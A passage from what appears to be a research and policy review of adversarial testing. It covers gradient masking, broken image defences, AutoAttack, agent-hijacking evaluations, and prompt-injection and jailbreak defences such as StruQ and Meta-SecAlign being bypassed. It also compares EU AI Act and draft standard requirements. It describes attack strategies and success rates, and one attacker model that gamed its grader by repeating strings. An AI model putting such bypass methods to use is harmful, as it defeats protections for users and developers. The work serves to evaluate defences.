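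Nasr and colleagues ran into the problem described in the fifth step when they attacked Data Sentinel, which detects prompt injections by checking whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret key. Their attacking model scored close to zero early in its training. It then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that broke the defence. A tester who had stopped before that point would have reported that the detector was robust.

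Nasr and colleagues also saw why the seventh step is necessary. While training against a defence called StruQ, their attacker learned to repeat a string many times. This raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. When the grader is itself a language model, an attack can also fool it as well as the target. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand. Automatic graders can also miss successful attacks. In their contest for human attackers, the automatic grader sometimes got the outcome wrong, and human judges ruled on appeals.

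### Checks for gradient masking

If gradient-based attacks fail, testers have to find out whether the model has lost its weak points or gradient masking is hiding them. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack that may change the picture without limit still fails sometimes.
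- Random search, with 100,000 samples or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack is not working properly. An attacker who may move every pixel halfway across its range can turn any picture into plain grey, so an attack with that much freedom should leave any classifier doing no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks picture by picture, because two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different pictures.

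A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise to the network. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect some useless defences to pass their own checklist.

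### The record of broken image defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly.

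Two techniques did most of the work. Some defences clean the picture with a step g that has no usable gradient before passing it to the classifier f. Since the cleaned picture looks much like the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step as usual but leave it out when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Other defences alter the picture at random, so that a gradient computed for one random alteration t is useless for the next. Here the attacker averages over n of them:

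$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

One such defence resizes and pads each picture at random. Its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other combined single-step training with examples from an earlier model, but its claim was much weaker, at 16% accuracy against changes half as large.

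By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and found attacks that substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

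Several defences in the two studies combined adversarial training with another component. The table gives the accuracy of four of them on CIFAR-10.

| Component added to adversarial training | Original test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values recoded as rows of zeros and ones | 80% | 30% |
| Only the largest outputs of each layer kept | 50% | 0.16% |
| Random pixels removed and reconstructed | 50% | 32% |
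| A separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

PGD training alone gives between 40% and 50%, so each addition made the classifier less robust. These developers attacked the current model during training, as the min-max formula requires. But either the added component weakened the training attack or the attack had a poorly chosen objective, so the classifier was never trained on the changes that would later break it.

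### AutoAttack

Building an attack for each defence takes skill and time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a test that anyone can run without adjusting it. It applies four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

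The two versions of PGD differ in the loss that they try to raise. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier's probability for the correct class approaches 1. A classifier can therefore block the attack simply by being extremely confident. The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

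Here c is the classifier's score for the correct class, w is its highest score for any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are its highest and third-highest scores overall. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 10 and two others 6 and 2. The total probability it assigns to the wrong classes is about 0.018, and the DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the classifier's answers stay the same, but the probability it assigns to the wrong classes falls to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A computer rounds this to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, but the DLR is still −0.5.

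Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. In all but one case they measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One model kept 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the DLR attack.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and one defence in the table above, which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, shows why. Its developers had reported 52.4% accuracy for one adversarially trained model. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for the same defence reduced a similar model to 0.16%. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists each model's lowest known accuracy beside its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. AutoAttack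 is still commonly used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

### The agent hijacking evaluation of January 2025

Language-model developers had to learn the same lesson. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a test of agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reports that the October 2024 version of the model resisted known prompt injections much better than the previous one. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

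The institute then worked with red-teamers from its British counterpart to write attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of user tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on other tasks from the same setting. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings (travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment an agent runs in.

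In a second experiment, repeated attempts raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The rate varied widely between tasks; if it had been 57% for each, 25 independent attempts would almost always have succeeded on all of them. Attempts to steal and delete a user's files seldom worked, while attempts to run a malicious program often did. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because tasks differ in harm as well as success rate. Its staff also had to fix bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before they could rely on the scores.

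### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues applied the same approach to 12 published defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on adversarial data, four filter inputs or outputs, and two rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

The researchers had four kinds of attack and chose the ones that they thought most likely to work on each defence:

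- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used on only one defence because they consider gradient methods unreliable for text.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model that had read the methods section of the defence's own paper. In each session it made five attempts at a task, seeing the target's answer and a score after each one. It had 32 sessions per task.
- The search attack had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the most promising attacks so far, with up to 800 queries to the target in each scenario. A separate model gave every attempt a mark from 1 to 10.
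- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, but these figures depend partly on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack's success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across the defences. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to raise these rates.

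The three defences trained on adversarial data did badly. StruQ is meant to stop text in a document from changing the model's task, but the reinforcement-learning attack made the model output the attacker's chosen phrase in every case tested. The same kind of attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, on 100% of HarmBench's requests. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, but the search attack raised the rate to 96%.

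Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with additional training, so it can be compared directly with the original model. Nasr and colleagues tested both models on 80 attack scenarios and on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. They found that the static attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 5% of the time, slightly more than the reported 2%.

| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
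| Success of a static attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of the search attack | 100% | 96% |
| Median queries to first success | 14 | 37 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 56.7% | 73.2% |

The training removed most of the static attack's success and did not visibly harm ordinary performance. It also more than doubled the number of queries the search needed, to 37, but a determined attacker can easily make that many. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools, though, and Meta-SecAlign's developers had trained it on injections from fixed templates in tasks without tools.

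### Whether training on fixed attacks generalises

Nasr and colleagues explain these failures by comparison with image classifiers. In their view, training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, does not generalise to new attacks. Only training that searches for new attacks against the current model has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack the search covered.

Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it on its own, because they never trained the same model both ways. One of their results also complicates the explanation. Data Sentinel's developers had trained its detector with a min-max objective, but the reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it in every case. The four image defences in the earlier table failed the same way. Searching for new attacks during training is evidently not enough if the search is weak.

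Later defences show that training on a fixed collection of attacks can give robustness that carries over to some new ones. GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks from an attacker that was no longer being trained, and the PIPETTE defence on a collection gathered in advance. Adaptive attacks seldom succeeded against either. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in the contest scenarios, and PIPETTE's genetic search succeeded against that defence 10% of the time or less. These collections were larger or more varied than the ones used to train StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

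How far it carries over is uncertain, because neither defence has faced an attacker as well matched to it as Nasr and colleagues' attackers were to their targets. The PIPETTE experiments included an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method, and the genetic search broke it in 12.5% of cases. Nasr and colleagues broke the 70-billion-parameter version in 96%. The models and test cases differ, but the genetic search was also a much weaker attacker, using a small language model and fewer attempts. PIPETTE's low attack success rates might rise a good deal under the stronger search. GPT-5.6 also looked weaker against Gray Swan's contest attacks than against GPT-Red's.

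The explanation therefore seems right about small or repetitive collections, and too strong as a general rule about attacks gathered in advance.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human participants directly with the search attack in 29 scenarios, each a combination of a defence, a model and a task. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 69% of the scenarios with 800 queries.

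The comparison favours people in one respect, because it counts hundreds of participants as a single attacker, while the search ran only once per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. Few individual submissions worked, with at most 2.4% succeeding against MELON on any of the six models tested. The 100% figure therefore means that a large group of motivated people will find an attack that works, which is the right measure for a product that anyone can attack.

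In a later competition, described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. The participants broke every model at least once, but they broke some far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more robust. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on the most robust ones. A tester who can run only one round of human attacks would therefore learn more by collecting them on a robust model.

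Human testing is also becoming harder to organise. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that skilled participants in the company's first contest, in 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that models have since become substantially more robust and that attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company's October 2026 contest in indirect prompt injection offered $300,000 in prizes.

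Automated attackers may make up some of the difference. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised stronger algorithms for attacking language models than those that already existed.

### The objection that such attackers are unrealistic

Many of these tests give the attacker the defence's design, its weights or a great deal of computation, which few real attackers have. A defence that fails in these tests might still be useful against ordinary criminals. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests this possibility on nine image defences, using adaptive attackers who lack white-box access.

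Athalye and colleagues reply that a limit on computation is usually arbitrary. If an attack takes ten seconds against one model and one second against another, the first is not usefully more robust. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption. But they distinguish between needing more computation than anyone has and needing a few days on rented processors. When the search attack succeeded in their own tests, it took a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the combination of model and defence.

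The objection is stronger when it concerns feedback. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page may never see what the victim's agent did with it, whereas the search attack had access to the target's output after every query. Attackers can get around this by practising on their own copy of the same product. The resulting attacks often carry over, as those in the hijacking evaluation did when they were tried on new tasks and settings. Participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues could watch the agent work, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, and they still broke every scenario.

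## What current standards and laws ask of adversarial testing

The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the largest general-purpose models, but it sets no minimum strength for the attacks. A voluntary code adds detail for those models, and European standards bodies are drafting a standard for other AI systems. Under most of these texts, developers choose an attacker "appropriate" to the risk. A developer could therefore try to satisfy some of them with static tests, which have often made weak defences look strong.

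### Article 15 and high-risk systems

The EU AI Act sets technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include some used for biometric identification and some that protect patients' safety in medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while attacks come under cybersecurity. A system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance. Its protections must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and other attacks specific to AI.

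Machine-learning researchers usually call resistance to adversarial examples "robustness", so the legal and technical terms differ. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) try to connect the two vocabularies and identify shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, the Act's rule for the largest models.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions neither adversarial training nor adversarial testing. It also does not specify the attacker's skill, knowledge or budget, so the attacker could be a hobbyist or an intelligence service. It requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. It sets no measurement method itself, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods.

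### Later dates and ways around Article 15

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet.

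Some systems will not have to comply with it even then. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Such exemptions are common in product law, but they work badly for security because attacks on an unchanged design keep improving.

Other systems will meet the same goal through different laws. The Omnibus exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also limit Article 15 where another product law gives equal protection. A system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to products with digital elements, will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the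 manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue, so what assessors check under the Cyber Resilience Act may determine how much adversarial testing such a product gets.

### The ban on sexual images made without consent

According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the Omnibus has also prohibited, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider that did not design its system for this still breaks the law if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

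Under the regulation's preamble, those safeguards must take account of known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around them "without significant technical modification". This amounts to a rough threat model that covers someone who rewords a refused request, but probably not someone who downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them.

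The preamble lists refusal training and filters as possible safeguards and does not require adversarial testing. But safeguards are adequate only if they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output, and a provider could hardly show that without attacking them. A successful test may itself produce illegal material, so the preamble allows for red-teaming of systems that might generate child abuse material where national law gives testers a legal defence.

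### Article 55 and the largest models

The Act's explicit duty to test with attacks is in Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that arises from a model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU market. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page describes these providers as a small number of companies. They must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page.

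Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention adversarial training or specify the attacker's knowledge, effort or methods. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 114*) calls for evaluation, especially before a model's first release, and allows "internal or independent external testing".

Very different tests would fit this wording. In the 2025 agent hijacking evaluation, newly written attacks succeeded far more often than replayed ones. A developer who had run only the replayed attacks could have documented them as adversarial testing. A regulator could answer that such a test no longer reflects the state of the art, since researchers have for years expected tests to include adaptive attacks. However, the word "standardised" favours reusing the same attacks, and no single attack would have broken all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

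Article 55 requires providers to test for systemic risks, so it may not cover an attack that makes an assistant forward one user's email to a stranger, even though prompt-injection research deals largely with harms of this kind.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet Article 55 by following a code of practice. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what this involves. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Omnibus confirmed that codes do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal advantage a company gains by following an official harmonised standard.

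Signatories to the code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to undo its safety training. The code's examples of safeguards include filters and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, but not adversarial training.

The appendices, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, give some indication of how capable the attacker in a test must be. When evaluators measure what a model can do, they must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are studying. Elicitation means the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities, for example with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. When evaluators test the safeguards, they must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques", and test a safeguard more thoroughly the more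 the developer relies on it.

The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Under that definition, replaying old attacks should not be enough. But the appendix on safeguards does not explicitly require adaptive attacks, so a signatory and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could disagree about whether a test was good enough.

The code is more specific about what evaluators should get. Where appropriate, they should have the model's gradients, activations and written reasoning, as well as a version with as few safeguards as possible. For most risks and methods, the code gives 20 business days or longer as a suitable period. Evaluators should also have "adequate" computation, but the code gives no figure for this, and time alone may not help them much. For example, one of the new adversaries trained to beat the Go program KataGo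 took about 500 processor-days. Finishing that in 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, would have required at least 18 processors.

Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially or operationally. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than another already judged safe. They are also exempt if they searched early and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

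After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. They may not train their models on the evaluators' inputs or the resulting outputs without permission. This last rule keeps the evaluators' attacks available for held-out testing. The attacks might make good training examples, but a model trained on them could pass the next test by recognising them.

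### Retesting and reporting under the code

Signatories must carry out a full assessment before release and again afterwards in certain circumstances, for example when new information undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points they choose, such as a stage of training or an increase in computation. These lighter tests may be automated and need not meet the standards in the appendix. Signatories can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

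Developers who follow the code must leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for evaluations that failed to bring out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that attackers get around, so it covers what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. The code does not fix the size of the margin, and nobody can calculate it from the test result alone.

The report that the AI Office receives on each model must describe the evaluators' access and resources, so an official could see that a low attack success rate came from a small attack budget. The report must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If an attack works one time in ten, five independent samples will include no success about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

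### An attacker with a budget, but for a different threat

The code does quantify the attacker in one place. Signatories must protect their models against theft by outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. These groups already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

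This attacker is trying to steal the model's weights. The code gives no comparable team size, period or budget for jailbreaks and other attacks on the model's behaviour. Protecting weights is a different task because it is mostly ordinary computer security, in which testers have decades of experience. But the definition shows that the drafters could specify an attacker's resources without prescribing how the attacker works.

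### The draft European standard

A standard may eventually settle some of what Article 15 leaves open. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), to support the article's paragraph on cybersecurity. If the EU lists the finished version in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will gain a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Its clauses could then matter more to developers than the law's general wording.

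CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* is behind schedule. Its catalogue entry gives August 2025 as the date for submitting it to public enquiry, but it was not submitted until 7 May 2026. In Germany, comments closed on 15 July, according to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). The catalogue lists publication for January 2027 and marks the document as not harmonised. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for enquiry in May.

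The cybersecurity draft has headings for most of the questions that Article 15 omits, including how to identify relevant attacks, what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, when to test during a system's life, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. It has no separate heading for the attacker's effort or for adapting attacks to the defence. The whole testing clause is about three pages long and also covers poisoned data and stolen information, so it has little room for detailed methods for each kind of AI system.

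The draft also defines an adversarial example narrowly, as an input with a small change from a typical one, and it defines direct and indirect prompt injections separately. A developer who tested a language-model agent only with small changes to its usual inputs would miss prompt injections.

Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the standard will let providers use another measure and justify it in their technical documentation. The drafters say this is because methods are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than for others. They also warn that the standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

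### Guidance from ETSI, the UK and the US

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has published a general security standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It applies to systems that people will use, but not to those that academics build only for research. The standard follows a voluntary code from the UK government, which in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed taking the code to a global standards body. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the code, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code of Practice* (2025), lists a duty to "design AI systems to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Developers and operators must also consider attacks specific to AI when they analyse threats. As summarised, neither duty specifies how capable the attacker should be.

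ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers methods in more detail, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. It divides attacks into those that need full knowledge of the model, including FGSM and PGD, and those that need none, such as Square Attack. The choice of attack can determine the test result, as it did for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples.

The ETSI report also describes criteria for deciding when testing is complete. Some measure how many of a network's neurons the test inputs have activated. They don't count the kinds of attack tried, so a test could score well without including the attack that breaks the model. Others measure how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes. The report covers only individual machine-learning components, so a team testing a whole agent, with its tools and files, would also need other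 guidance.

In the United States, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues links a model's resilience to the strength of the attacks used in its training. It also warns that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of computation. The taxonomy gives developers a common vocabulary but does not require anyone to train or test in a particular way. CAISI's advice on agent hijacking is also non-binding.

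Part 2 of the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness, published in 2023, deals with formal methods, which try to prove that no permitted change to an input will alter a network's answer. Such a proof does not depend on an attacker's skill, but it covers only the changes in the threat model and is hard to obtain for large models. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft takes one of its definitions from ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security, which was also still a draft.

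### A proposal to grade attackers

A proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 25959, would describe the attacker in much more detail. BSI, the UK's national standards body, presents the proposal on a consultation page titled *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*. The standard would mainly cover image recognition, in uses such as face recognition, driverless cars and video surveillance.

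The proposal builds on ISO/IEC's *Requirements and methodology for IT security evaluation* (2026), the latest edition of a general method for evaluating security products. That method calculates each attack scenario's "attack potential" by adding scores for five factors: the time the attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. Laboratories can then concentrate on attacks up to the level that a product is supposed to withstand.

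The proposers argue that laboratories need further guidance to apply the general version to deep learning. Laboratories have to search published work for possible attacks, and about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common flaw in ordinary software. An evaluation at a low level of assurance should take no more than a few months, which is too little time to examine all the papers.

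The new standard would restate the factors in terms that machine-learning researchers use, such as white-box or black-box access, processor time, the number of queries and how visible the change is. The level of risk would then determine which attacks the laboratory considers:

- For a low-risk personal product, it would concentrate on black-box attacks by someone with little knowledge of deep learning.
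- For a product such as an automatic checkout, it would look at physical attacks that have worked in the real world, for instance a printed patch that makes an expensive item register as a cheap one.
- For a driverless car, it would assume an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and the details of its defence.

At the highest level, the laboratory should use methods that can break "the same or similar defence measure", and make promising digital attacks work under realistic camera angles and lighting. This comes close to requiring adaptive attacks, but it would be enough only if the laboratory adapted those methods to the product. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the developers whose work they checked had not adapted their attacks in this way.

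A weakness of the lower levels is that they leave out attacks that take a lot of skill to develop, even though other people may be able to copy such an attack once someone has published it. The proposal also mainly concerns images, where researchers can define the permitted changes precisely. It is harder to apply to language models.

### How the texts compare

The table shows what each text specifies about the test itself, including what the two drafts or proposals contain so far.

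| Text and status in December 2026 | Attacker's access | Effort | Adaptation to the defence | Independent testers | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15: applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set | No interval, but performance must stay consistent over the system's life |
| AI Act, Article 55: binding | Not set | Not set | Not set, but tools must reflect the state of the art | Optional | Continuous risk assessment, under the preamble |
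| Omnibus ban on sexual images: binding | Foreseeable circumvention without major technical changes | Not set | Not set | Not set | Providers must correct reported misuse |
| Code of Practice: voluntary | Up to gradients and activations, where appropriate | At least 20 business days in most cases, with adequate computation | State-of-the-art techniques | Required, with exceptions | Before release and in certain cases afterwards, with lighter tests between |
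| prEN 18282: draft | Clause on the attacker's knowledge | No separate clause | No separate clause | No separate clause | Clause on when to test |
| ETSI testing report: guidance only | Full or no knowledge | Criteria for stopping | No separate clause | No separate clause | No separate clause |
| ISO/IEC 25959: proposal | Depends on the level of risk | Processor time, queries and expertise | Attacks on similar defences at the highest level | Third-party laboratory | Not set |

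The Code of Practice covers more of these points than either article of the Act, but it is voluntary. The proposal that describes an attacker most precisely has no legal force.

### Whether the requirements are too vague to bind

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed cases of red-teaming from industry and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They found that the exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and the decisions that followed. The purpose was often vague. They accept that red-teaming can be useful, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

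The Code of Practice, which came after their survey, addresses part of this criticism. Signatories must link their tests to specific risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report what the evaluators were given. Article 55 alone requires much less. One developer could technically comply by replaying a public set of jailbreaks and another by running new attacks for months, and their attack success rates would not be comparable.

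The code deliberately leaves methods open. Samwald and colleagues call finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge", and they wanted to credit developers who reach equal or better safety in other ways. They also ask readers to interpret the code in light of its aim, because AI is changing quickly. An earlier version, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), contained no key performance indicators, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final text. They had strengthened the reporting duties instead.

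The history of image defences suggests that standards and laws should not prescribe specific attacks. If a rule in 2015 had required testing with FGSM, it would soon have approved networks that PGD could break completely. A fixed list of jailbreaks would also become outdated, and developers could train their models on it.

That argument is weaker for the attacker's strength, because a rule can state how much the attacker knows, how long the attacker works and whether the attacks must adapt to the defence, all without naming any attack. The code already does something similar for the theft of model weights. These requirements would need revision as attacks became easier to carry out, and developers could treat a minimum as a target and never exceed it. But without them, the strength of the test depends on the meaning of "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art", which the developer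 is the first to decide.

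## How a standard could require enough attack refinement

An assessor can check what the testers had to work with, how long they tried, how they changed their attacks and why they stopped. A standard could set minimum requirements for each of these, so that less depends on what a developer considers "appropriate". An assessor could not check a requirement to find every failure in a model, because nobody has a complete list.

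Published proposals cover part of what such a standard would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out five steps for testing safeguards against misuse. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are considering, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The document also recommends that outside parties gather or review some of the evidence. The steps don't specify how hard testers must attack the safeguards.

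Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn the five steps into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, propose on behalf of the research organisation FAR.AI a "Minimal Standard" based on a large set of static jailbreaks. Neither proposal combines adaptive attacks with a minimum budget and a rule for stopping. A standard would have to take those parts directly from the research into attack strength.

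### Access to the model

Clymer and colleagues propose giving red-teamers at least the access and information that real attackers will have. A standard could also require developers to give them gradients and the model's written reasoning, which the EU's code of practice already suggests where appropriate. This would catch failures that gradient masking hides, and would partly make up for testers having weeks when attackers have years. It would also take up the developer's engineering time and add some risk of leaks.

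Testers also need access to the right version of a model. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that only the released product fully represents the safeguards users will meet, but by the time it can be tested, users already have access. Testing an earlier version can give misleading results. Ehghaghi and colleagues used ready-made templates to attack successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. Within ten attempts, the templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage of fine-tuning and 90% after the last.

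A developer who handed over the first of these versions could have given complete access and still got a flattering result. A standard could prevent this by requiring a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and settings, which an assessor would compare with the released system's fingerprint.

### A minimum budget

Suppose that one model gives in at the first attempt on every request and another at the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% within ten attempts, though the second takes far more work to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot success against computation. For N requests and a limit of λ attempts on each, they calculate

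$$\hat R(\lambda) = \frac{\text{requests broken within } \lambda \text{ attempts}}{N}, \qquad \bar C(\lambda) = \frac{\text{computation used within } \lambda \text{ attempts}}{N}$$

The computation includes that of the target, any attacking model and the model that judges the answers, and the count for each request stops when an attack succeeds. Raising λ step by step gives the points of a risk-compute curve. The "compute to 50% risk" is the smallest value of C̄ at which attacks have succeeded on half the requests, or infinity if that never happens.

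For example, an attacker with four requests might break one on the first attempt, one on the second and one on the fourth, and never break the remaining one. If each attempt uses one unit of computation and the attacker stops once a request is broken, an attacker limited to two attempts per request breaks half of them and uses an average of (1 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.75 units per request. With a limit of four attempts, the attacker breaks three quarters and uses an average of 2.75 units.

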